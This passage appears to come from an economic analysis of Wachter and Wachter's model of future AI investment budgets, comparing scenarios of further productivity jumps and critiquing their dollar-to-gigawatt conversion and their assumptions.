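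| None | 25% | 5.4% | $441 billion | 1.3% | $40 billion | $68 billion |
| One | 50% | 19.7% | $1,186 billion | 3.1% | $107 billion | $77 billion |
| Two | 25% | 58.2% | $3,192 billion | 6.3% | $287 billion | $102 billion |

If companies invest a fixed share of GDP, two further jumps in GDP raise the budget only from $65 billion to $102 billion. Most of the difference between the scenarios comes from that share, which rises nearly fivefold between the first row and the last because AI becomes a much larger part of the economy. A forecaster who expects AI to transform the economy should therefore raise the share as well as GDP.

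In the scenario without further jumps, AI investment falls to $441 billion a year, about 60% below the $1.09 trillion that Wachter and Wachter expect for 2027, because companies have finished expanding and only replace old equipment. Spending can therefore drop sharply even if AI turns out to be as productive as its investors hoped.

Their conversion of dollars into power needs correcting. At their rate of $12.5 billion per gigawatt, the scenario without further jumps gives 141 gigawatts and the one with two jumps gives about 1,020. Spreading Epoch's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt over four years and adding $0.9 billion in annual operating costs gives $10.4 billion a year, so their rate looks more like the price of a year's use than a purchase price. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the two scenarios would give about 46 and 336 gigawatts.

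The model is weak evidence about a spending ceiling, because Wachter and Wachter infer the productivity gain from the spending itself. If companies are investing too much, the inferred gain is too high, and so is every budget in the table. They acknowledge that the boom could be a bubble, or that companies may be building for market shares that they cannot all win. They assume a 50% chance of each further jump to represent maximum uncertainty. They contrast their results with those of the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise productivity by only about 0.7 percentage points over ten years, which would leave the training budget almost unchanged.

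They also assume that companies can always raise the money they want at a given rate of return. The model therefore excludes cases like those of railroad and telecom companies, which lost access to credit while they were still building.
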